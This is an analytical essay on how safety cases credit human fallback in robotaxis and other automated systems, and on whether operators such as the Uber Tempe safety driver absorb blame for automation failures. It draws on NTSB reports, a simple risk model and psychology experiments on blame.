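# Does Crediting Human Fallback Inflate the Claimed Safety of Autonomous Systems?

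## What human fallback is and how it earns safety credit

Robotaxis, driverless trucks and many other robots depend on people for help when the automation gets stuck or fails. The person who helps, often from hundreds of miles away, is the human fallback. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) describes one case in its preliminary report *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On January 12, 2026, in Austin, Texas, an empty Waymo robotaxi met a school bus that was picking up children, with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car stopped, as Texas law requires. Its software then sent a remote agent in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent replied "No", and the car drove past the bus with the stop arms still out. Five other cars passed the same bus, and there was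 no crash.

Critics object that a developer who counts a human fallback as a safety measure makes the automation look safer than it is. They add that when something goes wrong, the operator takes the blame for a system they had limited control over. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone."

Whether the objection is right depends a good deal on what the developer has claimed and what the claim covers. Nearly all the evidence comes from road vehicles, so the numbers may not apply to delivery robots or drones, though the definitions and arithmetic below should.

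### Safety cases and safety credit

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Safety cases are central to UL 4600, a safety standard for vehicles and other products that "operate without human supervision" (UL Standards & Engagement, *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600*, 2023). *The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework* (Wagner and Carlan, 2024) describes three components: claims about the system, evidence such as test results and hazard analyses, and a rationale that connects the evidence to the claims. Engineers split each broad claim into narrower ones until evidence directly supports each of the narrowest claims.

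These documents now carry legal weight. In June 2026 the United Nations forum that harmonises vehicle rules adopted its first regulation for fully driverless systems. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes the regulation as built around a safety-case approach.

Safety credit is the reduction in estimated risk that a safety case, or a looser safety claim, attributes to a given measure. In Wagner and Carlan's framework, engineers draw a fault tree for each hazard, which is a diagram of the combinations of causes that can produce it, and attach an estimated rate to each cause. Suppose a collision happens only if the software misjudges a gap and nobody catches the mistake. If the engineers estimate ten misjudgements per million miles and assume that a person catches half of them, the person's safety credit is the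 resulting reduction from ten estimated collisions per million miles to five.

Other measures earn credit in the same way. Wagner and Carlan mention preventive maintenance, routes that avoid school zones and, during testing, safety drivers who can take over the vehicle.

### Assistants, drivers and monitors

"Human fallback" covers several different jobs. The usual definitions come from SAE International, the engineering body whose levels of driving automation the industry uses. In remote assistance, a person gives information or advice to a driverless vehicle in a situation it cannot handle, while the automation keeps driving. In remote driving, the remote person does some or all of the driving in real time, including steering and braking.

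*Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles* (Shi, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) proposes distinguishing remote assistance from remote driving by where human input enters the vehicle's software, which the paper divides into sensing, planning and acting. If the software uses the input to interpret the scene or plan a path, the person is assisting. If the input goes straight to the controllers or actuators, the person is driving. A remote worker who turns a steering wheel could therefore still be assisting, if the turn only indicates that the car should go round an object and the software works out the movement itself. By this test, the agent in Michigan was assisting. But the agent's one-word answer preceded an illegal pass, so classifying input as assistance gives little indication of how much depends on it.

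A safety monitor watches the automation continuously, in the vehicle or remotely, and has to step in when needed, even if the system doesn't request help. In *Human Roles in AVs and Embodied AI Systems*, the safety engineer Phil Koopman calls this job supervision and separates it from that of a "decider", who responds only when the system sends a question. A monitor has to notice problems without being prompted, but a decider relies on the software to detect them and receives no question if the software is wrong with high confidence.

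When a vehicle cannot continue and no help comes, it is normally meant to reach a minimal risk condition, which is a stable stopped state. Stopping can still be unsafe, though. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (Brettin, Salem and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car that calls a remote operator to get it through a construction site and loses the connection halfway. The car is then outside the conditions its designers planned for, and the operator can no longer control it properly. Several members of the same team had earlier simulated a remotely driven car that loses its connection on an urban road and brakes in a straight line with another vehicle behind it. Under their assumptions, that fallback was unsafe.

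### The model

Three quantities are enough to describe what the human does to the risk. Let f be the automation-alone rate, the rate of dangerous events that would occur if no human helped. Let p be the share of those dangerous failures that the human catches, and g the rate of dangerous events that the human causes. The whole-operation rate, H, is then

H = f(1 − p) + g

Koopman and Osyk (2019) published an earlier version of the first term in *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*. They treated the test vehicle and its supervisor as one system, whose failure rate includes the product of the automation's failure rate and the rate at which the supervisor fails to deal with those failures. The g term accounts for harm that the help itself can cause. For example, Shi and colleagues describe how an assistant who tells the car that an area is drivable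 may lead the software to ignore an object it had already detected.

For a human who acts only when asked, p breaks down further:

p = q × t × c

Here q is the share of dangerous failures in which the automation sends a request, t is the share of those requests that get an answer in time, and c is the share of timely answers that are correct. Because t and c each count only the cases that survived the previous step, the multiplication is exact and does not assume that the three are independent. (For a safety monitor, q becomes the share of failures that the person notices unprompted.)

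Each factor can fail in practice. In many of the incidents that *When Stopping Fails* (2026) reviews, first responders had to contact remote assistance or disable the self-driving system by hand, which suggests a problem with q or t. Brettin and colleagues consider it almost impossible to guarantee a connection reliable enough for t. The Austin case looks like a failure of c, because the request was sent and answered but the answer was wrong.

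The following numbers are invented, to show how the formula behaves.

| Symbol | Meaning | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| f | dangerous events with no human help | 10 per million miles |
| q | share of failures in which the automation sends a request | 0.80 |
| t | share of requests answered in time | 0.95 |
| c | share of timely answers that are correct | 0.95 |
| g | dangerous events the human causes | 0.1 per million miles |

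Multiplying the three shares gives p = 0.722. The whole-operation rate is 10 × 0.278 + 0.1, or 2.88 dangerous events per million miles. A developer who assumed that the human catches 95% of failures would claim a rate of 10 × 0.05 + 0.1, or 0.6, which is too low by a factor of 4.8.

The mistake is easy to make because 95% of timely answers in this example are correct, and an operations centre can measure that figure from its own log of questions and answers. But the log has no entries for failures in which the software never sent a question. Those make up a fifth of the total here, and training the remote staff would not prevent them. Even if staff answered every request instantly and correctly, two events per million miles would remain, more than three times the developer's claim.

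The human lowers the overall rate only when f × p is larger than g. In the example, the person prevents 7.22 events per million miles and causes 0.1. If better software cut f to 0.1 and nothing else changed, the person would prevent about 0.07 and still cause 0.1, so the operation would be slightly safer without them. g would probably shrink too, since better software should send fewer questions. But p could also change. Koopman and Osyk argue that people supervising a test vehicle find it harder to assure safety as the automation matures, so a catch rate measured on last year's software may be wrong for this year's.

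In the Austin case, whether the violation belongs in f or g also depends on what the robotaxi would have done had nobody answered. If it would have kept waiting for the bus, the agent caused the violation and it belongs in g. If the software would eventually have pulled away on its own, the violation belongs in f, and the agent failed to catch it. There is some reason to suspect the second, because Waymo had already recalled its cars over a software defect that could make them pass school buses after first slowing or stopping. According to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), the US road-safety regulator opened a new query in November 2026 into whether that fix had worked, because most of the incidents came after Waymo said it was complete. This does not establish what the car would have done on January 12. Any estimate of f rests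 on an assumption about what the vehicle does when no one replies, so a safety case needs to state that assumption to define its baseline.

### Explicit, implicit and disclaimed credit

Credit for human fallback is explicit when a safety case openly states that it relies on a person, which developers do not always do. For example, Koopman and Osyk's outline of a safety case for road testing relies on a human supervisor. It requires evidence that the supervisor is alert, responds in time and manages failures adequately, and that the automation fails in ways a human can realistically supervise. *Classification of Safety Driver Attention During Autonomous Vehicle Operation* (2023) starts from similar requirements and introduces a system that combines sensor data from the driver and the vehicle into a measure of attention, which is the sort of evidence explicit credit needs. Explicit credit may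 still be too generous, but a reviewer can find the number claimed and dispute it.

Human fallback receives implicit credit when a safety claim relies on results that the automation achieved with human help. *The Human Filter Pitfall for autonomous system safety* (2019), a post on an idea from Kane, Black and Koopman (2019), in *Credible Autonomy Safety Argumentation*, explains that human operators steer systems away from trouble, so an operating history recorded with people present may under-represent the failures that would occur without them. The post is mainly about data from ordinary human-driven cars, but its reasoning applies equally to automated ones. California required a trained safety driver in the supervised tests that supplied much of the early crash data on automated vehicles. A crash rate from those tests is a value of H. Anyone who quotes it as the software's performance credits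 the software for the driver's interventions, perhaps without noticing.

Disclaimed credit is credit that a company says it does not take. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group, says in its published guidance that remote assistance "cannot perform safety critical functions like the DDT" (the dynamic driving task, or roughly the moment-to-moment work of driving). Koopman disagrees in *What's the Deal with Robotaxi Remote Assistants?*, arguing that deciding whether a light is red or whether a car may pass a stopped school bus is part of driving.

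A company that sincerely disclaims credit for its remote staff has to show that f is low enough. Its fleet's crash record does not show this directly, because the remote staff were at work during the period it covers. If the company offers the record as proof anyway, it is taking the credit it disclaimed.

### A wrong figure and a mislabelled figure

People who say that human fallback inflates safety claims may mean either of two things. One is that the figure is wrong. In the invented example, the true rate for the whole operation is 2.88, not 0.6, and better measurement of q, t, c and g would correct the error.

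The other complaint is that the figure is accurate but mislabeled. The rate of 2.88 events per million miles is true of the cars and their remote staff together. The software alone would produce ten, so 2.88 is too low by a factor of about 3.5 when presented as the automation's safety record. Better measurements will not correct this error. If a developer offered 0.6 as the automation's own rate, the two errors would compound, and the figure would be too low by a factor of nearly 17.

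Mislabelling is a real risk because formal safety claims are often worded as claims about the machine. The top-level claim in Wagner and Carlan's framework is that "the autonomous driver is safe enough to operate" in its intended conditions, and they define an autonomous driver as a system that works without human intervention. The United Nations proposal for a global technical regulation, as GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises it, likewise calls for a safety case showing that the automation can safely perform the entire driving task. Read strictly, both require something close to f. But the United Nations rules are vague about the people involved. GlobalAutoRegs' *Remote Support for Automated Driving Systems* reports that one of the texts refers to remote activities 19 times and defines only one of them, remote termination.

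A passenger deciding whether to get into the car tonight can reasonably ignore the label, since H is the risk they face. The label matters when the support changes. Suppose the invented fleet grows faster than its remote staff, so that only half of the requests get an answer in time. The software is unchanged, but p drops from 0.722 to 0.38 and the whole-operation rate rises from 2.88 to 6.3 dangerous events per million miles. A regulator who had treated 2.88 as a property of the software would have had no reason to ask about staffing.

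## The argument that operators take the blame for automation

The person assigned to catch an automated system's failures is an obvious person to blame when a failure goes uncaught. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that designers, managers, software and operators share control of an automated system, but that responsibility for an accident tends to fall on the nearest operator.

The term "moral crumple zone" comes from the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. Here the human takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation. Elish thinks this can happen by accident or by intention. She means more than scapegoating, because the system's design and the press coverage can lead people to blame the operator even if nobody set out to do so.

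### Three Mile Island and Air France 447

Elish starts with the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on March 28, 1979. Maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally stopped the water that carries heat away from the reactor's cooling circuit. The reactor shut itself down as designed, but a relief valve then stuck open, and cooling water drained out. Backup pipes could not replace it because someone had left valves closed after a test two days earlier, and no indicator in the control room displayed their position. The operators relied on an indirect reading that suggested there was too much water, so they switched off the remaining emergency pumps. Over a third of the core melted.

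Elish accepts that the operators made things worse. But they had no direct gauge of the water level, managers had known about the clogging for weeks without shutting down the reactor, and workers had instructions to test the valves in a way that saved time and money. Newspapers focused mostly on the operators. Less than two weeks after the accident, a front-page headline in the Los Angeles Times attributed it primarily to human error. The presidential commission described systemic problems at the plant, but also wrote that the accident would have been a minor incident without human failures.

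If the commission was right about that, the event counts toward g, the rate of dangerous events that the human causes, because the automation might have coped had the operators left the pumps running. But the missing gauge helped cause their mistake, so designers are partly responsible for some of the events counted in g. Plant owners who blamed their operators for all of them would have little reason to install a gauge.

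Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the tubes that measure airspeed. The autopilot could not work without airspeed, so control passed to the pilots, without the protections that normally prevent a stall. One pilot pulled the nose up, which stalled the plane. Recovering from a stall requires lowering the nose. Another pilot pushed forward while the first pulled back, and neither could feel the other's inputs through the controls. Eventually the nose was so high that the computer rejected the reading as invalid and stopped announcing the stall. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the reading became valid again and the warning restarted.

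French investigators listed the frozen tubes, the feedback from the aircraft's systems, the crew's training, and the crew's responses among the causes, but the American news coverage that Elish describes led with the pilots. Airbus knew that the tubes could ice up and had begun replacing them, but this plane still had the old ones. Elish adds that the two junior pilots had spent most of their flying hours monitoring highly automated Airbuses, so they had little practice flying by hand.

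These two hand-picked accidents and handful of headlines are good evidence that operators can be blamed in this way, but weak evidence of how often it happens. Experiments on blame are better suited to measuring that. Elish accepts that automation has made air travel significantly safer overall and is not arguing against it.

### What an autopilot's certificate covers

Elish also explains how an autopilot can be cleared of fault in a crash like this. Regulators certify it as software that works under a limited range of conditions. Outside that range, it has worked correctly if it hands over control and gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. The outcome then depends on how the pilot, the displays and the controls work together, and no certificate covers that combination. So if the plane crashes after a correct handover, the autopilot has not malfunctioned under the terms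 of its certificate, and the pilot is the only part of the system left that could have failed.

That last step is too strong for accident investigations, since the French investigators did name causes other than the pilots. It does hold for anyone who judges the autopilot only by whether it met its specification. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue more generally in *Unsafe at any AUC* that accidents can happen when every component meets its specification, so good components don't establish that a system is safe.

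The same reasoning applies to robotaxis. Suppose a developer counts its software as working whenever it sends a remote agent a question at the right moment. In the Austin school bus case, the software sent the question and the agent gave the wrong answer. Under that rule, the developer would record one human error and no software failure, whatever the software did afterwards.

### Why the Therac-25 technicians escaped blame

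Operators do not always take the blame. In the mid-1980s, a computerised radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave massive overdoses in six known accidents. According to Elish, when technicians typed certain commands quickly, the machine could deliver a dose but display an error suggesting that it had not, so they gave another. The New York Times blamed a "Computer Mistake" in a headline, and the manufacturer faced numerous lawsuits.

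Elish uses the contrast to work out when a moral crumple zone is likely to form. Heavy publicity straight after an accident makes one more likely, because people settle on a culprit before anyone has examined the design. The Therac-25 accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer.

Blame also depends on what the operator could see. The Therac-25 technicians had no sign of a malfunction except patients' reports of pain, while the operators at Three Mile Island and the pilots of Flight 447 knew that something was wrong and seemed able to fix it. The Therac-25 also failed to do what its designers intended. Elish thinks the systems in the other two cases performed as designed, which made it easier to treat the humans as the faulty part.

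Three cases are too few to establish any of this firmly. The Therac-25 is also a poor model for accountability. Kroll and colleagues cite it as a case where overconfidence in the design led people to ignore or discount the incidents, and the technicians escaped blame partly because the facts came out slowly.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

At 9:58 p.m. on March 18, 2018, a Volvo SUV running Uber's experimental self-driving software struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety monitor, was in the driver's seat. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives a timeline of the six seconds before impact.

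| Seconds before impact | Software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | has not yet detected Herzberg | looks down |
| 5.6 | detects her and classifies her as a vehicle | looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | switches between "vehicle" and "other"; predicts that she is stationary or travelling along the next lane | looking down |
| 2.6 | classifies her as a bicycle | looking down |
| 1.5 | classifies her as "other", partly in the car's lane; plans to steer around her | looking down |
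| 1.2 | finds that it can no longer steer around her; holds off braking for one second | looking down |
| about 1 | still holding off | looks up |
| 0.2 | sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | looking ahead |
| 0.02 | disengages | starts to steer |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. The software had detected her early enough but never classified her as a pedestrian. Its designers had not accounted for jaywalkers, although Uber trained its operators to expect them. The software also discarded her earlier positions each time it reclassified her, so it could not determine that she was crossing the road.

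In an emergency, Uber relied mainly on the operator for protection. It had restricted the software's braking because it worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. If avoiding a collision required braking harder than about 0.7 g, the software waited one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. It did not alert the operator when that second began. If the permitted braking still could not prevent the collision, the software would not brake hard just to soften the impact.

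Uber had also set Volvo's own emergency braking to switch off whenever Uber's software was driving. The two sets of radars could interfere with each other, and the brakes had no way to prioritise between two sources of commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, assuming ideal sensors. The braking system avoided her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

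Vasquez's phone was streaming a television show for the whole trip. She spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards where she had put the phone, and glanced that way 23 times in roughly the last three minutes. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react, and would probably have avoided the crash or reduced its severity. Vasquez told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, but the tablet's data contradicted this. Her lawyers later said in court that she was looking at Uber's staff messaging app while the show played, according to Fox News.

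The investigators also strongly criticized Uber. Its self-driving division had no safety department, no dedicated safety manager and no formal safety plan. About five months before the crash, it had gone from two operators per car to one, which let it run more cars. Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the footage, usually only after someone reported a problem. Even so, they caught 18 operators breaking the phone policy between April 2017 and February 2018. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's footage. She had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode, and Uber had given her a performance award.

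The NTSB determined that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the software because her phone distracted her. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and failure to deal with automation complacency, which is the tendency to stop paying close attention to a system that seldom fails. It also listed Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

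### How the criminal cases ended

Elish's article is about public perceptions of blame, not legal liability, though she suspects that those perceptions influence liability. The two matched in Tempe, where the city's police chief said soon after the crash that Uber was probably not at fault and that charges against the backup driver were possible.

Prosecutors in Maricopa County had previously worked with Uber, so they passed the charging decision to the Yavapai County Attorney. Polk (2019), who held that office, explained the referral in a letter of March 4, 2019, and found no basis for criminal liability on Uber's part. The law firm Jones Day (2019) pointed out that she gave no reasons for this finding. According to Insurance Journal (2019), she did recommend that the police investigate Vasquez further. The NTSB adopted its final report eight months later, so she did not have its full findings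 about Uber when she made her decision.

Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide on September 15, 2020, according to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*. Her lawyers asked the county attorney to drop the charge (Kratter and Morrison, *Demand For Dismissal*, 2022). On July 28, 2023, Vasquez pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation (NHPR, *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment in pedestrian death*, 2023). Maricopa County Superior Court's *Probation Sentencing Order* (2023) lists the offence as "undesignated". It would become a misdemeanor only if she completed her probation, according to ABC15's *Back-up driver in deadly Uber crash pleads guilty to reduced charge*.

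At the hearing, one of Vasquez's lawyers said that she, Uber, the state government and Herzberg all bore some responsibility. 12News published this along with a statement in which the county attorney held Vasquez responsible for operating the vehicle and did not mention Uber. Uber had settled with Herzberg's family soon after the crash.

### From blame to an inflated safety claim

So far this is an argument about who gets the blame. It takes a few more steps to turn it into an argument about safety credit:

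1. A developer's safety case relies on a person to catch certain failures of the automation.
2. When the person misses one, whoever records the event puts it down to human error.
3. The automation's own record therefore stays clean.
4. The developer bases its next safety claim on that record.

If all four hold, the next claim makes the automation look safer than it is. In the invented fleet from earlier, the remote staff miss 2.78 dangerous events per million miles. In two of those, the software never asks for help, so the developer can hardly blame the staff. Blaming them for the other 0.78 would lower the software's recorded rate from 2.78 to 2. A safety monitor, however, has to notice every problem unprompted. If the fleet used monitors with the same catch rate instead, the developer could attribute all 2.78 to human error and record a rate of zero for the software. The argument is therefore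 much stronger against claims that rely on monitors like Vasquez than against claims that rely on remote assistants.

Uber, for example, clearly relied on its operator. It had no formal safety plan, let alone a safety case, but it designed the braking on the assumption that the operator would step in. Robotaxi companies that say they claim no safety credit for their remote staff would deny relying on anyone in this way.

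Records differ on whether the failure to intervene was human error. The criminal courts convicted one person and no company. The NTSB, which by regulation does not assign fault, gave a much fuller account. Its statement of probable cause covers the phone, the management failures and the pedestrian, but not the software's inability to recognise a person pushing a bicycle, which appears in the detailed findings.

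The weakest step is the claim that the automation's record stays clean. A single crash can count as a failure of both the software and the operator, and blaming the operator doesn't remove the software's failure from the record. After the Tempe crash, a public timeline listed the software's mistakes, and Uber fixed many of them. Its new software kept track of an object's earlier positions when the classification changed, allowed for jaywalkers and no longer waited a second before emergency braking. Uber also found a way to leave Volvo's emergency braking on. When Uber simulated the crash with the newer software, the car braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided Herzberg. The claim seems more plausible for minor incidents, where no outside body investigates and the company decides what to call the cause.

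There is some evidence that developers use an apparently clean record to justify later decisions. Bruce Landsberg, then the NTSB's vice chairman, wrote in a separate statement that Uber dropped the second operator partly because "everything was going so well". Uber said it wanted more cars on the road and that a new tablet had made the work simpler. Boeing is a clearer example. According to Kroll and colleagues, it argued to regulators that a subsystem's success in a military aircraft was sufficient evidence for using it in the 737 MAX, where it worked differently and contributed to fatal crashes. But neither record came from blaming operators for earlier failures.

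Tempe is therefore a better example of lopsided blame than of an inflated safety claim. A safety claim can also be inflated without unfair blame. A developer who records a negligent operator as the sole cause of a crash gets the same inflated safety figure as one who blames an operator who did nothing wrong.

### When blame is fair

An obvious reply to Elish is that some operators really are negligent. Vasquez had three weeks of training, knew that Uber prohibited phone use and had a television show playing anyway. A duty to watch the road does little to protect people if operators face no consequences for ignoring it.

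*Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) offers a way to work out how much blame is fair by separating four things that people often confuse: causing an event, having a duty connected with it, being legally liable for it and being morally responsible for it. A factor is a cause if it was a necessary part of some set of conditions that was enough to produce the event. Vasquez's inattention and Uber's software both meet this test, so finding that one was a cause doesn't rule out the other.

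For moral blame, they then require that a person helped to cause the event, could in practice have chosen otherwise, could have foreseen the consequences, and fell short of a moral duty or of the care that people owe one another. Vasquez seems to meet all of these conditions. Nobody made her stream the show, and her training covered jaywalking pedestrians. She said that Herzberg "came out of nowhere", but ignorance is a poor excuse here. Devitt (2022), writing about military operators, argues that people who lacked the relevant information are not to blame unless their own actions kept them from having it.

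The job Uber gave her is harder to defend. Porter and colleagues say that a duty should be clear, suited to the context, achievable given the person's abilities and support, and compatible with their other duties. Uber's instructions were clear enough, but they conflicted slightly because a lone operator had to look away from the road to log events on the tablet. The data rule that out as the reason she looked away in this crash.

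The main problem is whether the duty was achievable. An attentive person could probably have avoided hitting Herzberg, but Uber needed someone who would still be attentive after dozens of uneventful trips. The NTSB wrote that humans are very poor at monitoring automation for failures and get worse as failures become rarer. Uber let operators drive for up to ten hours, with a compulsory break only after four and a half. After the crash, it limited them to four hours per shift in the driver's seat, with a break after two, and brought back the second operator. It also installed a camera that chimes and sends a report to a supervisor when the driver looks away for several seconds.

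The NTSB called Vasquez's distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. That seems generous, because complacency explains a wandering gaze better than it explains watching a television show. But Uber had already caught 18 other operators using their phones, so it had good reason to expect an operator to be looking down when the software failed. Those changes also partly answer the point about accountability, because a supervisor who hears about a long glance at a phone can act that night, while the courts took more than five years and could act only because someone had died.

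Porter and colleagues conclude that Vasquez was certainly negligent, but object that she alone carried criminal liability despite well-documented engineering failures. This seems right. Blaming one party does not reduce another's blame, and convicting Vasquez did not require clearing Uber. Whether the law should place more of the liability on companies is a question for reformers. Koopman worries about the opposite problem with driverless cars, that no person will be accountable at all.

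Remote agents will often have a stronger defence than Vasquez, who could have braked at any moment. The agent in the Austin case answered a question while the software drove, and judging that answer fairly would mean considering how clearly the agent could see the bus, how long they had to decide and what else they were handling.

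## Measuring whether operators are blamed beyond their control

Psychologists can test Elish's argument, which implies that people will blame an operator for a failure more than the operator's control over the system warrants. The test requires measuring both blame and control. Blame is fairly easy to measure, because researchers can describe a crash and ask people to rate each party's blame from 0 to 100. Control is harder to measure, and most of the experiments don't try. They compare blame for a human with blame for a machine, which shows whether people treat the two differently but not whether either is blamed more than its control warrants.

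### Crashes in which both the human and the machine err

Awad and Levine (2020), in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, ran five studies about a car with two drivers. The primary driver drives, and the secondary driver monitors and should intervene if the primary driver makes an error. Either can be a human or a machine. In the main stories, the car kills a pedestrian in one of two ways:

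- **Missed intervention:** the primary driver stays on a course that will hit the pedestrian, and the secondary driver fails to swerve. Both have erred.
- **Bad intervention:** the primary driver is on a safe course, and the secondary driver swerves into the pedestrian. Only the secondary driver has erred.

After a bad intervention, participants put most of the blame on the driver who swerved, whether human or machine. After a missed intervention, they blamed the human more than the machine in all five studies, but the gap varied a lot.

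| Study | Participants | Story | Extra blame for the human (points out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 786 recruited online | short description of a crash | 16.9 |
| 2 | 382 recruited online | short description of a crash | 17.5 |
| 3 | 389 recruited online | the car must hit either one person or five | 3.6 |
| 4 | 375 recruited online | mock news article | 10.7 |
| 5 | 2,000, representative of the US population | mock news article | 2.6 |

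Study 5 has by far the best sample and the smallest gap. It used the same set-up as Study 4, so the gap probably fell from 10.7 points to 2.6 because the participants were different. A 2.6-point gap is statistically reliable in a sample that large, but it is hard to describe as the human absorbing the blame.

An earlier version of the paper, *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018), helps explain the gap because it gives the average rating for each kind of car. In Study 1, a human who failed to correct a machine scored 72.7 and one who failed to correct another human scored 74.0, so working with a machine did not increase the human's blame. Instead, a machine acting as the primary driver received less blame for the same mistake when its monitor was a human (57.2) than when its monitor was a machine (about 68).

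This is a weaker effect than the one Elish describes, since people blame the machine less when a human is monitoring it but don't blame the human more. The reduced blame for the machine may matter more for safety claims, though. In Study 2, people found the same software error less blameworthy when a human could have corrected it. The machine's blame score for failing to avoid the pedestrian was 75.6 when it drove alone and 59.5 when it had a human monitor.

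The gap was also smaller when the machine drove and the human monitored, which is the arrangement closest to a safety monitor's role. The human scored 15.5 points higher than the machine in Study 1 and 10.7 points higher in Study 2, compared with about 24 points in both studies when the human drove and the machine was the backup.

### Why other experiments find more blame for the machine

Several experiments suggest the opposite. Franklin, Awad and Lagnado (2021), in *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, gave 198 people six stories each and another 317 people five stories each, all about a driver whose mistake caused a crash. Participants blamed machine drivers more than human drivers overall. In similar experiments led by Peng Liu, described in the Society for Risk Analysis' *People Blame a Vehicle's Automated System More Than Its Driver* (2021), participants assigned more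 blame, wanted more compensation for the victim and judged the crash more severe when the automation caused it than when a human driver did.

Only one party was at fault in each of these crashes, which is the most obvious difference in design. The researchers compared ratings of a machine at fault in one crash with ratings of a human at fault in another, so neither had anyone to share the blame with. Awad and Levine's result depends on two parties failing in the same crash, as happens when a human fallback misses a failure of the automation.

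That explains why the human penalty disappears, but not why the machine does worse. In Awad and Levine's Study 2, a human driving alone and a machine driving alone received almost identical blame, 75.7 and 75.6. Meier, Wylie and Laham, in *Who's to Blame?*, also found no difference. In their three studies, with 628 participants in total, a human and a machine acted independently. In the first two, breaking a norm increased blame by the same amount whether the human or the machine did it.

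Participants in Franklin and colleagues' study thought machines were more likely than human drivers to make a mistake, which counts against the idea that people blame machines more because they expect them to drive better. The researchers suggest that people may still hold machines to a higher standard, but they had no data that could settle this.

The outcome also affects how people assign responsibility. In *Intelligence brings responsibility*, participants rated a human driver as more responsible than an active AI assistant after a crash, but rated the two as equally responsible when there was no crash.

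People may be more lenient towards someone who hands over a task and has no duty to supervise it. Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2021), in *Hiding Behind Machines*, tested this with 149 participants and real money. Players solved puzzles, then chose whether their own answers or a delegate's would determine another player's payment. The delegate was either a person or an algorithm with the same error rate as the people in the room. The other player could then raise or cut the decision-maker's pay. When the delegate failed, these players treated people who had relied on the algorithm better than people who had relied on another human. A robotaxi company resembles these delegators more than its remote agents do, so this leniency might benefit the company but not the agents. But the experiment involved individuals and puzzles, and people may judge companies differently.

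### Whether people adjust blame to control

None of these results shows that operators are blamed for more than they could control. In Awad and Levine's missed-intervention cases, the human monitor could have swerved but didn't, so a high blame rating may be fair.

Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022), in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, came closer by asking about both control and responsibility. They told 250 people about a car that drives itself for a long time, then meets a situation it cannot handle and asks the driver to take over immediately. The driver fails, and the car crashes. Each participant read one of five versions, in which the driver was attentive, looking for a podcast, reading the news, briefly thinking about dinner or daydreaming about a holiday. Participants rated the driver's ability to take control, then how responsible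 the driver, the car and the manufacturer were.

Participants understood that distraction made the driver less able to respond, but they still held the driver mainly responsible. They rated the car's responsibility about 65 points lower than the driver's, and the manufacturer's about 56 points lower. Lower ratings of the driver's ability did not go with lower ratings of the driver's responsibility. Whether the driver had chosen to be distracted or had just let their mind wander made no detectable difference.

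Beckers and colleagues argue that responsibility should not exceed ability, and conclude that the public's judgments are often unreasonable. The ratings don't directly support this conclusion, because 40 out of 100 for ability and 70 out of 100 for responsibility don't measure the same thing. Distraction is also a confound, because it reduces a driver's ability, which should reduce blame, but is also a lapse, which should increase it, so the two effects could cancel out. The attentive driver is a better test, and received only about 10 points less blame than the distracted ones. A cleaner experiment would keep the driver attentive throughout and vary only the time available to react.

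People do respond to larger differences in control. Beckers and colleagues cite several studies in which blame shifted to the vehicle or manufacturer when the occupant could not override the automation. But in *Blame of crash causation across varying levels of vehicle automation* (2019), 37.4% of student participants still blamed the driver in the fully automated scenario. These results suggest that people notice whether the human has a means of taking control, but pay less attention to whether the human had a realistic chance to use it.

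### What the operator adds to the outcome

The experiments measure control by asking people for their opinions about it. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, propose calculating it. They separate role responsibility (the operator's duties) from causal responsibility (how much the operator contributes to outcomes). A moral crumple zone is roughly a job with a lot of role responsibility and little causal responsibility.

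For a system that gives a simple alert, the ResQu measure is

causal responsibility = H(X | Y) / H(X)

Here X is the human's action and Y is the automation's output. The entropy H(X) measures the uncertainty about what the human will do, and H(X | Y) measures the uncertainty that remains once the automation's output is known. The score is 0 for an operator who always follows the automation, because its output completely predicts their action, and 1 for an operator whose actions have no connection with the output.

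*Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) applied the measure to an Israeli dairy with 30 milk tanks. When a sensor reports that a tank is empty, the control-room operator presses a button that flushes it with detergent. About once a month, a sensor fails and reports a full tank as empty. Because each tank empties nearly five times a day, only about one alert in 4,000 is false. The operators estimated that they correctly remembered which tanks held milk about 90% of the time.

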